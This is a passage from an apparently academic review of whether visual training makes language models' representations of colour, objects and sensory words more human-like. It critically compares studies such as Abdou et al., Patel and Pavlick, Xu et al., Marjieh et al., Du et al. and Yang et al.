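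Some findings about children fit this position. Bender and Koller cite Dutch children who liked watching German television but did not pick up German, and infants in English-speaking homes who learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a visiting speaker but not from television. They use these cases to show that exposure to speech isn't enough to learn a language. Because television also has pictures, the cases are also evidence that adding passive vision isn't enough. This evidence is only suggestive for models, which train on far more material than any child could watch.

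Chalmers objects, as he does for the other senses, that bodily action may be part of some thoughts but not all. There is also an empirical objection. People write a great deal about what they do with their hands, and Chalmers reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt a text-only model's representations to control action, with only brief further training. If the knowledge were wholly missing from text, brief training shouldn't be enough. Defenders of embodiment can reply that this shows a model learning *from* action once it is trained to act, and that knowing that a plate will wobble is different from knowing how to throw it. The frisbee question can't settle this because it has been in print since 2020, and any recent model may have been trained on it and the discussion of it.

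### What each position predicts

These arguments are mostly about meaning, and none is enough by itself to predict how a model will score on a test. But they lead to different expectations about where visual experience should make a model more human-like.

| Position | Given text alone, after visual training | Given an image with the question | Where to look for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight grounds words | Closer to people | Closer still | Colour, shape and other visible properties, much less for words like "justice" |
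| Text is enough | No change, if the training information was equal | No better than a full written description | Nowhere in particular |
| Attached vision stays outside the reasoning | No change | Closer to people | Only questions about what is in the image |
| Action or a body is needed | Somewhat closer | Closer | Visible properties, but not weight, texture, grip or movement |

If visual training makes no difference when models are tested on text alone, two of the positions could explain it. The way to tell them apart is to look at how human-like the text-only model was to begin with. If text is enough, a strong text-only model should already be near the noise ceiling, even for visible properties. If it falls well short and visual training doesn't help, it seems more likely that the model doesn't use what it learned from images when it reasons.

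The view that sight is enough and the view that a body is needed lead to the same predictions about colour. To tell them apart, researchers need to test things people learn by handling objects, such as how heavy a brick is or how to grip a hammer. Human ratings of sensory and motor words can supply such items. Even if models that see do better on them, the improvement could come from images, because a photograph of a hand around a hammer shows a good deal about grip.

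Chalmers's prediction is the hardest to refute. In an ordinary matched pair, the vision-language model has been trained on more information as well as a different kind, so a gain from visual training wouldn't count against the prediction. A gain in a small model wouldn't either, because the model may not be powerful enough for the prediction to apply.

If seeing makes a model think more like a person, the gain should be largest for visible properties. But training on captions alone, without any pictures, could produce the same pattern, because captions often mention colours, shapes and positions that other writing leaves out.

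## What text-only models already know about the visible world

To determine what sight adds to a language model, researchers first need to know how much the model has learned about the visible world from text. Several early tests used colour because people perceive it only with their eyes and psychologists have measured precisely how it looks to them.

### Colour words in text-only embeddings

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares how text-only models represent colour words with how people see the colours. The researchers used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. For each of the 18 most common colour words, the researchers averaged the positions of the samples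 that people had given that name, which gave each word a single point in the space.

The models were BERT and two relatives, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The researchers put each colour word into many plain sentences like "the skirt is red", averaged the resulting vectors, and ran a representational similarity analysis on the 18 words. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23 on Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 by chance. A τ of 0.24 means that for two random pairs of colours, the model's vectors match human perception on which pair is more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

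The match is real but modest, and it doesn't require a large model. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, scored 0.23.

A second test gave much higher figures, but it is weaker evidence than the similarity analysis. The researchers trained a regression to predict a sample's position in CIELAB from the embeddings of the words people used for it. With BERT's embeddings, the regression explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did when they shuffled the colours. The vector for each sample was a blend of the 18 word vectors, weighted by how many people had used each word, so the regression's input already included how people had named the sample. Almost any 18 distinct vectors might therefore have done nearly as well. Simple counts of which words occur together scored between 70 and 72 points.

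Abdou and colleagues also found that words for warm colours matched better than words for cool ones. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, while those that describe many different things matched better. In preliminary tests, two early vision-language models gave much the same results as the text-only ones.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, went beyond basic colour words, the easy case, and repeated the comparison with 953,522 colour names made up by users of a website. The match was generally low, and it fell as the names became more subjective, with "mathematically perfect purple" among the most subjective. They suggest that such names may require grounding. However, they did not measure how well people could do, and it's hard to see how a person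 could guess the colour that a stranger had called "mysterious skyscape". After a few examples, the same models did surprisingly well at filling in a missing word, such as "darker" or "lighter", in a comparison of two names. They had learned something about how the colours relate, even where a regression could not recover the colours themselves.

### From a few examples to a whole set of words

A person who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether text-only models can make the same inference. Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut because nobody had ever shown it one. But if a model has already learned how words relate to each other, a few examples of what some words stand for might be enough for it to work out the rest.

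The models accept only text, so Patel and Pavlick had to represent directions and colours as text. For directions, they used small grids of zeros containing a single 1, and the right answer for a 1 in the top right corner was "northeast". For colours, they used RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light, so (255, 0, 0) is red. The prompt gave examples for some words, such as "north" and "east", and the test used others, such as "south" and "west". For colours, a model might receive examples of the basic colours and many shades of red, then have to name navy blue.

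Tables of colour names and RGB codes are common on the web, so a model could succeed by recalling them. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space. "Red" now went with the wrong code, but it kept its relation to "blue" and every other colour. In a further version they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations too. A model that relies on memory should fail in the rotated world, while one that relies on relations should do as well there as in the original and fail only in the random one. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, followed the second pattern:

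| Words held back from the examples | Original world | Rotated world | Random world | Guessing among the words in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours (367 names) | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 was still wrong most of the time, even though the scoring was generous and counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". The four smaller models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, performed close to chance on directions. But the rotation control rules out the simplest explanation of GPT-3's results. In these domains, text teaches some structure that a handful of examples can connect to something outside ordinary language. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would work with a landscape, which is very different from a grid of digits.

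### Matching colours to ideas

People associate colours with almost anything, including "love" and "driving". *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make the same associations, using 70 concepts and 71 colours spread over the visible range. For each concept, about 50 students saw one coloured square at a time and rated how strongly they associated it with the concept, on a slider from "not at all" to "very much". GPT-4 received the concept and a hex code, the six-character code web pages use for a colour (#FFFFFF is white), and answered with a number from 0 to 1.

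For each concept, the researchers correlated the model's 71 ratings with the students' average ratings. The mean correlation was 0.71, and individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. To set a ceiling, the researchers repeatedly split the students into two groups and compared the groups, which gave 0.93. The model did badly on concepts without characteristic colours, such as "bird", about which the students also agreed less. Once the researchers allowed for this, the model did as well on abstract concepts as on concrete ones. "Love", for example, has no visible colour, but it has strong colour associations that a model can learn from text.

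The comparison with vision-language models gave these averages:

| Model | How it received the colour | Mean correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hex code | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, average of ten answers | Hex code | 0.73 |
| GPT-4V | Coloured square | 0.76 |
| GPT-4V | Coloured square and hex code | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3, 4 billion parameters | Hex code | 0.37 or 0.39 (the paper gives both) |
| Qwen-3-VL, 4 billion parameters | Coloured square and hex code | 0.50 |

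Giving GPT-4V a coloured square instead of a hex code made no reliable difference, but giving it both made a reliable one. The Qwen result is more informative, because the two Qwen models have the same size and similar designs. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination of text and image information. It isn't clear how much of it comes from visual training, since Qwen-3-VL also received the square with each question. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to compare both models on the hex code alone. The GPT-4 figures are also a problem, because the paper treats GPT-4 as a language-only model in this comparison but calls it multimodal elsewhere, and OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show which description is right.

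A method that collects pixel colours from image searches for each concept predicted these associations less well than GPT-4 did from codes, with a mean correlation of 0.57. The colours people associate with a concept evidently depend on more than the colours in pictures of it.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe hex codes as a text counterpart of vision. This complicates the argument from reporting bias, because writers may leave out a sheep's colour, but the code for a drawing of a sheep has to specify one. The training text of large models includes a lot of such code. A model that learns from it arguably still relies on what other people have seen, but the text-only model already has that information, so a vision encoder has to add something beyond it.

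### Drawing without seeing

Text-only models can also draw whole pictures by writing code. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of GPT-3.5 and the text version of GPT-4 to write programs that draw simple shapes, 1,000 kinds of object and 1,000 scenes. The models used four programming languages in turn, so that a good result would not depend on any one language. The researchers scored each drawing by having CLIP rank all the captions in its category by how well they fitted the drawing, then recording the rank of the correct caption. These ranks correlated at 0.82 with human judgments.

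The models wrote code that drew many recognisable scenes, including a birthday boy with a car-shaped cake. Objects were harder to draw than shapes, and scenes were harder still. The drawings mostly lacked texture, the shapes were imprecise, and objects that should have touched often did not. Digits were difficult for every model. The researchers repeatedly told GPT-3.5 that its code did not represent the subject accurately and asked how it could do better. Its drawings improved, and after 20 rounds they were about as good as GPT-4's. This worked better than picking the best of 20 separate attempts. The researchers never showed the model an image, so it must have had more information about the subject than its first drawing used.

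The models did badly at the reverse task, recognising drawings from their code. The team asked people to draw objects and scenes in a simple paint program, converted their strokes into code, and had the models choose the right description from five. GPT-4 got 23% for objects and 21% for scenes, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and the best result by any model was 38%. A person who can draw a frog can recognise someone else's drawing of one, but these models could draw a typical frog and fail to recognise an unusual one. That looks more like an ability to draw a stock image than a general idea of what frogs look like.

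Sharma and colleagues also trained a vision network on the drawings, without labels, and tested how well a simple classifier could use the network's features to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. The classifier was right 36% of the time, compared with 4% using an untrained network and 56% using one trained on real photographs, so the drawings contain some of the structure of real images. Training on abstract textures from human-written programs worked better, giving 45%, and adding the drawings to those textures raised accuracy by only about one point.

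Current models draw far better, but they have also trained on images. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra 200 prompts to draw by writing code, then had another model check whether each drawing contained the right objects in the right numbers and positions. Letting GPT-6-Astra look at its canvas raised the share of checks passed only slightly, from 83.0% to 85.6%. How much training on images helped is unknown, because there is no text-only GPT-6-Astra to compare it with.

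The same researchers tested something close to Chalmers's claim that a powerful model can translate between images and text with almost no loss. GPT-6-Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, converted 200 pictures into drawing code before it received any questions about them. It then answered 69.0% of the questions correctly from the code alone and 74.0% from the original pictures, so the translation was good but lost some information.

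### Concepts learned by predicting text

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested language models on thousands of everyday objects and argue that predicting text is enough to produce human-like concepts. Their main model was LLaMA3-70B, a base model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. They gave it a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. It was right 80% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 89% with 24. To represent each concept, they used the vector the model formed just before it answered. This avoids the problem of ambiguous words such as "bat", whose embedding mixes the animal with the sports equipment.

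These vectors matched human judgments well on several tests. The researchers used them to predict human ratings of objects on scales such as the speed or size of animals. Across 52 combinations of category and scale, the median correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human raters. Sorting objects by their vectors into categories such as animals and food gave the same answer as people 91% of the time.

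The hardest test was a set of human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. Guessing gives 33%, and the noise ceiling is about 68%. LLaMA3-70B reached 52%, just over half the way from guessing to the ceiling. It did only slightly better than a much smaller, older set of vectors, which has a separate entry for each sense of a word and reached 50%. It erred most often when people had chosen by colour or texture. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the dimensions behind the human judgments from the model's vectors, they reconstructed colour least accurately, followed by texture and shape.

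People made the odd-one-out judgments while looking at photographs, while the model worked from written descriptions. Some of the gap may therefore come from details of the photographs, such as the colour of a particular mug, rather than from what people know about mugs. Even so, the model falls short on visible properties, as expected if sight grounds the meanings of words. If text were enough in practice, a model of this size should have come much closer to the ceiling on those properties. Xu and colleagues conclude that such information may be inefficient to learn from language alone, or even absent from it.

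### Whether images and text lead to the same representation

Researchers can also study what text conveys by comparing a language model with a vision model trained without text. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models come to represent things in similar ways even if one trains on images and another on text. They argue that images and text reflect the same world, so a model that learns either one well enough should arrive at the same underlying structure. If the hypothesis is right, a language model has already learned from text much of what a vision encoder could add.

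The usual test requires a set of pictures with captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, used 1,024 pairs. The vision model turns every picture into a vector, and the language model does the same with every caption. For picture number i, the researchers list the 10 other pictures with the nearest vectors, V_i. For caption number i, they list the 10 other captions with the nearest vectors, L_i. The score is the average share of the two lists that coincides:

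score = (1/N) Σ |V_i ∩ L_i| / k, with N = 1,024 and k = 10

If pairs 12, 300 and 851 are on both of pair 7's lists of 10 nearest neighbours and the other entries differ, pair 7 scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would share about 10 in 1,023 of their neighbours by chance, which gives a score of 0.01. Unlike representational similarity analysis, this measure ignores everything beyond the nearest neighbours. Its scores also depend on the pool size, N, and the number of neighbours, k. Koepke and colleagues, whose results Herbst and colleagues build on, found that the score falls if the pool grows while k stays at 10.

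On pictures from Wikipedia with short and often uninformative captions, the best match between the vision model DINOv3 and the text-only model Qwen3-8B was 0.143. That is about 15 times the chance level, but fewer than two neighbours in ten agree. Two vision models compared with each other reached 0.538 on the same pictures, and two language models reached about 0.5. With better captions, some pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, which is higher than CLIP's two encoders, even though those were trained specifically to match pictures with captions.

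A score of 0.3 might mean only that the two models agree on each picture's general topic. Suppose the 1,024 pictures fell into 30 equal topics, such as dogs, kitchens and trains, and both models sorted them perfectly but chose neighbours at random within each topic. Each picture would have about 33 others in its topic, and the two lists would share about 10 in 33 of their neighbours, a score of 0.3.

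He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, investigated what the agreement consists of. They measured it differently, by fitting a regression from one model's vectors to the other's, and found it strongest in the middle to late layers of both. Turning the pictures grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not weaken the match, but removing the background did, and removing the people and objects weakened it more. Cutting the captions down to their nouns lowered the match moderately when the researchers predicted language vectors from vision vectors, and scrambling the word order lowered it most. A scrambled caption still contains all the nouns, so that drop may partly reflect how badly language models handle garbled input.

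Text-only models and vision models agree on more than the topic of a picture. When people had chosen between two images generated from the same prompt, the image they preferred also matched the prompt better when the models' vectors were compared. But the result for grey pictures suggests that colour contributes little to this agreement. A text-only model can agree closely with a vision model about scenes and still lack much of what people know about how things look.

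Researchers also dispute whether convergence increases as language models improve. Huh and colleagues reported that it did, while Koepke and colleagues found that the trend did not extend to newer models. Herbst and colleagues found that the answer depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a broad knowledge test and its match with DINOv3 was 0.46 for the Wikipedia pictures and 0.66 for pictures with careful, detailed descriptions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length did not explain the difference. The match was not significantly related to the models' mathematics scores, which makes sense if the models are converging in their knowledge of things and scenes.

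None of these comparisons includes people, and two models could agree with each other without resembling us. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange 100 photographs by similarity and, in another session, arrange 100 captions of the same scenes. The average arrangements correlated at 0.78. The correlation between individuals was only 0.16, so the common structure is clear only after averaging out a lot of personal variation. For people too, a one-sentence caption preserves most of what makes one scene seem similar to another. Seeing therefore has less to add to a language model's grasp of scenes than to its grasp of colour and texture.

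### What people blind from birth learn from language

Studies of people blind from birth are another way to find out what language conveys about appearance. Locke and Hume thought that someone born blind could have no coherent knowledge of colour. Abdou and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 and 2020 that contradict this, in which people born blind showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. Xu and colleagues conclude more cautiously from related work that people born blind learn about visual properties mainly by inference, and that their knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people.

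Some visible properties are easier to infer from language than others. Someone who hears that an ibis is a wading bird can work out that it has feathers, long legs and probably a long beak, but not that it is white or scarlet. Somebody has to mention the colour, and people often don't. This would explain why colour is a weak point for both blind people and text-only models. If so, the problem is at least partly in what language contains, and a larger model trained on the same text would not fully solve it.

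Blind people are an imperfect comparison for text-only models because they have other senses. They learn what "round" and "rough" mean by touch, and learn about space by moving through it, so their knowledge of shape, texture and layout is little evidence of what words alone can teach. This matters less for colour, which touch and hearing don't detect. But a blind person who hears that bananas are yellow has held, peeled and eaten bananas, and can connect the new fact to that experience. A text-only model can connect it only to more text, though it has vastly more text than any person could hear in a lifetime, including colour codes and drawing programs that no one reads aloud. Blind people therefore show that a mind can learn a good deal about colour without seeing it, but not that a system could do so without any senses at all.

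## Testing whether vision changes what words mean to a model

Text-only models are weakest on colour and texture, so if learning from images changes what words mean to a model, the change should be easiest to find there. The two best-known studies that report such a change either compared models of different generations or gave photographs to only one of the models. Studies that gave matched pairs of models the same text have found much smaller differences.

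### Rating words on 18 dimensions

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models repeat two large surveys about English words. In the first survey, 829 people had rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete each one is, and how easy it is to imagine. The researchers used seven of these scales, none of which is about a particular sense or movement. In the second survey, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including interoception (the sense of the state of one's own body), and by acting with each of five parts of the body. "Flower", for example, has one rating for smell and another for the torso. The seven scales and these 11 ratings give 18 dimensions, and 4,442 words appear in both surveys.

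As far as their makers have disclosed, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. All four received the words and instructions as text, so the study concerns visual training, not visual input. When the researchers asked how much the models experienced each thing, they got the reply that a model has no body. They then asked how much "human beings" experience it, so the ratings are predictions about people.

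GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. To allow for disagreement among people, Xu and colleagues also compared single runs of each model with single raters. In 16 of the 28 combinations of a model and a non-sensory dimension, they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true of 4 of the 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement. All six sensory and motor cases involved GPT-4.

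Xu and colleagues describe this as a steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor dimensions, but it was less steady when they used representational similarity analysis to compare how the models and people organise words. All four models were most similar to people on the non-sensory dimensions, but the pattern differed by company. For the two OpenAI models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower on the motor dimensions. For the two Google models, it was already about 0.23 lower on the sensory dimensions and fell no further on the motor ones.

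Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the poor results on movement. People may write less about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Those who think models need a body would expect the second explanation, but the ratings fit both equally well.

The evidence for vision comes from a further analysis. For each dimension, the researchers calculated how much closer to people the model trained on images was than the text-only model from the same company. They put the correlations on a transformed scale first:

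gain = z(r_vision) − z(r_text), where z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

They then measured how visual each dimension is by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for sight. Ease of imagining scored 0.69 and concreteness 0.62, while taste and the torso scored close to zero. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the most visual dimensions. This measure explained 70% of the variation in those gains and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

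Xu and colleagues conclude that visual input is a major factor in GPT-4's closer match to people. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) also take the study to show that vision adds to what language provides.

### What else could explain the gains

GPT-4 is newer and far more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained either. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the analysis as a pilot. But they relied on the dimensions on which GPT-4 was better, not on its being better overall, and a general improvement might seem unlikely to favour visual dimensions.

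It could favour them if those were the dimensions with most room to improve. The study includes a check that helps to test this. For some dimensions, the researchers compared the survey ratings with ratings from a separate group of people, which gives a rough ceiling for a model:

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 and people | GPT-4 and people | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
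| Feeling of control | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Excitement | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On the first three dimensions, GPT-3.5 already agreed with people about as well as the two groups agreed with each other, so GPT-4 had little room to improve. Only concreteness left much room, and it is also the only strongly visual dimension of the four. GPT-4's gain there could be due to vision or to any other improvement over GPT-3.5, which was poor at judging concreteness.

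The transformed scale also makes gains near 1 count for more. A rise from 0.71 to 0.93 counts as a gain of 0.77, while an equally large rise from 0.20 to 0.42 counts as only 0.25. This is reasonable because the first rise removes most of the remaining error. But it gives extra weight to concreteness and ease of imagining, two of the most visual dimensions, because GPT-4 ended above 0.9 on both.

Each regression also has only 18 data points, and they aren't all independent. The four most visual dimensions (sight, ease of imagining, concreteness and touch) partly measure the same thing, because things that people can easily picture tend to be concrete, visible and touchable. For the Google models, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.04 to 0.82, which is compatible with almost no relationship. PaLM also failed to return ratings for many words, and the researchers had its sensory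 ratings for only 2,474 of the 4,442.

GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at judging which words people connect with taste, and seeing photographs of food is an unlikely reason for such a large improvement. In the comparison with single raters, GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other. For GPT-4, the gap was 0.05. No other dimension improved as much on this measure, including sight, which went from 1.44 below to 0.47 above. This measure differs from the one in the regression, and it depends on how much people vary.

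Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, an open model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as further evidence that language models have trouble with the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its result suggests that a model can match people as well as GPT-4 did without learning from any images. It came out more than a year and a half after GPT-4, so better training on text may have made up for the lack of images.

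### Gains in hearing and taste

If images made GPT-4 more human-like, it should have improved more on colour than on sounds or tastes. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024). They asked each model how similar two stimuli were, describing the stimuli in text, such as colours by their hex codes or tones by their frequencies. They averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with people's judgments.

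GPT-4's judgments of colour correlated with people's at 0.84, 0.15 higher than the average of the other models. But it also improved by 0.16 on musical pitch, 0.16 on taste and 0.14 on spoken consonants. It did not improve on loudness or on timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved because it had learned from richer text. Images may have contributed to the gain on colour, but GPT-4 must have improved on pitch for other reasons, and those may be enough to explain the gain on colour too.

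Memorization alone does not explain the high scores. The researchers collected the pitch and consonant judgments themselves, so the models could not have trained on them. When they shifted each tone slightly away from the standard musical notes, to keep the models from relying on a memorized table, GPT-4's correlation with human pitch judgments rose from 0.92 to 0.95. The judgments of two halves of the human listeners also correlated at 0.95.

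Pictures did not help GPT-4 either when it received them with the question. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.77 when it saw the colours, 0.79 when it got only their names and 0.84 with hex codes. The 0.77 comes from a single set of answers because image requests were limited, which may have lowered it slightly.

In a further test, Marjieh and colleagues had models and people choose one of 15 names for each of 330 colour samples. They measured how similarly two sets of answers divided up the samples, on an index where 1 means identically and 0 means no better than chance. Two groups of English speakers scored about 0.75 against each other. Against English speakers, GPT-3 scored 0.39, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 and GPT-4 scored 0.59. In Russian, the scores were 0.35, 0.50 and 0.54. In both languages, scores rose more between the two text-only models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, than from GPT-3.5 to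 GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had also learned from text that Russian speakers have separate basic words for light and dark blue.

Xu et al. and Marjieh et al. asked about different things, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. A model could predict how much people use sight to experience a flower without being good at comparing two shades of pink. But both studies treat the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as possible evidence about vision, and Marjieh et al. used sounds as a control.

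### Choosing the odd one out

The other well-known study in favour of vision is *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which collected judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. Its 1,854 objects allow about 1.06 billion combinations of three. The researchers used 4.7 million of these, which more than 12,000 people had already judged from photographs. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5, using the objects' names and definitions, and to Gemini Pro Vision, using photographs.

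From each set of answers, they worked out what the choices depended on. The method gives every object a list of numbers, none below zero and most of them close to it, and each position in the list is one dimension. The similarity of two objects i and j is the product of their numbers on each dimension, added up over all dimensions, x_i · x_j. The probability that i and j go together, which makes k the odd one out, is

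p = exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)]

A computer adjusts the numbers until they predict the choices as well as possible. No one chooses the dimensions in advance, and people name them afterwards by looking at which objects score highest on each one.

Suppose a lemon and a banana each score 1 on a dimension for food and 1 on a dimension for yellow, and a hammer scores 0 on both. The fruits have a similarity of 2 to each other and 0 to the hammer, so the hammer is the odd one out with a probability of e² / (e² + 2), or 79%. Without the dimension for yellow, the probability falls to 58%. If people's choices depend on colour, the method therefore needs a dimension for colour to predict them well.

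Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that earlier research had found for people. GPT-3.5 had 31 dimensions that correlated with a human one at above 0.4, and Gemini had 42. That threshold is low, because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. People had dimensions for red, white, black and round objects, whereas GPT-3.5 had none for colour or shape. Gemini had some for shape and for how crowded a picture looks, but none for particular colours.

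Gemini had more of the visual dimensions that people use, but GPT-3.5 was closer to people in how accurately its dimensions sorted objects into categories. The researchers used each set of dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories, such as animals and vehicles. GPT-3.5's dimensions gave the right category for 83.4% of objects, Gemini's for 78.3%, and people's for 87.1%.

The study shows that a model given photographs organises objects more as people do when they look at photographs, but not that visual training changed what the words mean to the model, because Gemini never did the task from words alone. The two models also come from different companies. Du and colleagues also compared two open models, with the same problem. The text-only Llama 3.1 correlated with people at 0.51 and Qwen2-VL, which received pictures, at 0.70. Du and colleagues report that a text-only model comes closer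 to people when it is given descriptions of the particular photographs, which include details such as colour, so some of Gemini's advantage came from information that the definitions left out.

To learn whether visual training itself makes a model's choices more like people's, researchers would have to give the same written descriptions to two otherwise matched models, one trained on images and one not, and compare each model's answers with people's.

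### Matched pairs in 2021

Yun and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2021, though with different tests. In one test, the models had to choose the better of two ways to do something practical, such as removing the gloss from furniture with steel wool or with a cotton ball. VisualBERT, their model trained on captioned photographs, beat its caption-only control by 1.0, 2.3 or 3.0 percentage points, depending on how the researchers read out the answers. Their video model's results ranged from 0.4 points below its control to 1.3 above. The photographs seem to have helped a little, mostly when the two answers differed by only a word or two.

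Another test used nearly 12,000 passages from a how-to website, in which an adjective for a visible property modified a noun. If a model captures the meaning of "sharp", its vector for the knife in "a sharp knife" should be closer to its vectors for other sharp knives than to those for dull ones. Learning from photographs raised the score from 0.54 to 0.56, while learning from video lowered it from 0.69 to 0.67, and both changes were within the variation between repeated runs. The researchers also trained a classifier to name the adjective from the model's vector for the noun. It was right at least 97% of the time for every model, so vision could barely improve the result. A model could do well on this test by carrying over the adjective from the passage, without encoding what sharp knives look like.

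A second study from 2021 found more of an effect. Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández tested how well word vectors from BERT and several early vision-language models matched people's ratings of how similar words are. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vision-language models did better than BERT on concrete words but had little or no advantage on abstract ones. This pattern would be expected if sight grounds words, but the captions alone could also have produced it.

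### Matched pairs of newer models

Yang and colleagues point out that these earlier results partly conflict and came from small models. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about vision and 400 about hearing, touch, taste and smell. One question asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another asks whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The questions contain no pictures, so they allow a fair comparison between a text-only model and the vision-language model built from it.

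Yang and colleagues report results for four pairs. The gains are in percentage points:

| Text-only model | Its score | Vision-language model | Gain, all questions | Gain, vision | Gain, other senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | +3.4 | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | +2.7 | +4.5 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | +1.6 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
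| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | +1.6 | +1.7 | +1.3 |

The average gain is 2.32 points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. That is a fair description of its size, but the results fit a small benefit better than no benefit. All four gains are positive, and so are all four on the visual questions. With 1,400 questions, two equally good models could easily differ by a point or two, so no single pair is convincing. But if vision made no difference, all four gains would be positive by chance about one time in sixteen.

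It isn't clear that the benefit came from the images. The average gain is 2.7 points on vision and 1.4 on the other senses. A larger gain on vision is what we would expect if images helped, but the Vicuna pair gained more on the other senses. One of the other pairs compares Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, which has had instruction tuning, with the base model Qwen2-7B, which has not. Compared with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct scored 5.9 points higher on vision and 3.6 lower on the other senses. Using that comparison instead changes the average gains across the four pairs to 3.7 points on vision and 0.2 on the other senses, which looks much more like an effect of learning from images. But Yang and colleagues had no controls trained on the same extra text without the images.

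Among the closed models, the text-only Qwen-Max scored 68.7% and the vision-language Qwen-VL-Max scored 64.7%. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how the two are related, so they are not a matched pair. On the visual questions, Qwen-Max had the best score of any model, including the vision-language ones, at 61.1%.

The best model overall was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 69.0%, while people scored 86.0%. The human figure comes from only seven graduate students, who got just 66% on questions about the attributes of colours, such as whether burgundy is a more purplish or a more orangish red. The models date from about 2024, and current ones are much stronger, so the gap between their scores and the human score is weak evidence about models today.

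The hardest questions for the models were about rotating shapes, cutting symbols in half and the positions of body parts. One question was which way the lower part of a 3 opens after a horizontal cut. A model may know what a 3 looks like and still not work out the answer, so the test measures spatial reasoning as well as knowledge of how things look. Practice with similar questions had a far larger effect than visual training. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on part of the set, using only text, and its score on the remaining questions rose from 58% to 79%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with this kind of question.

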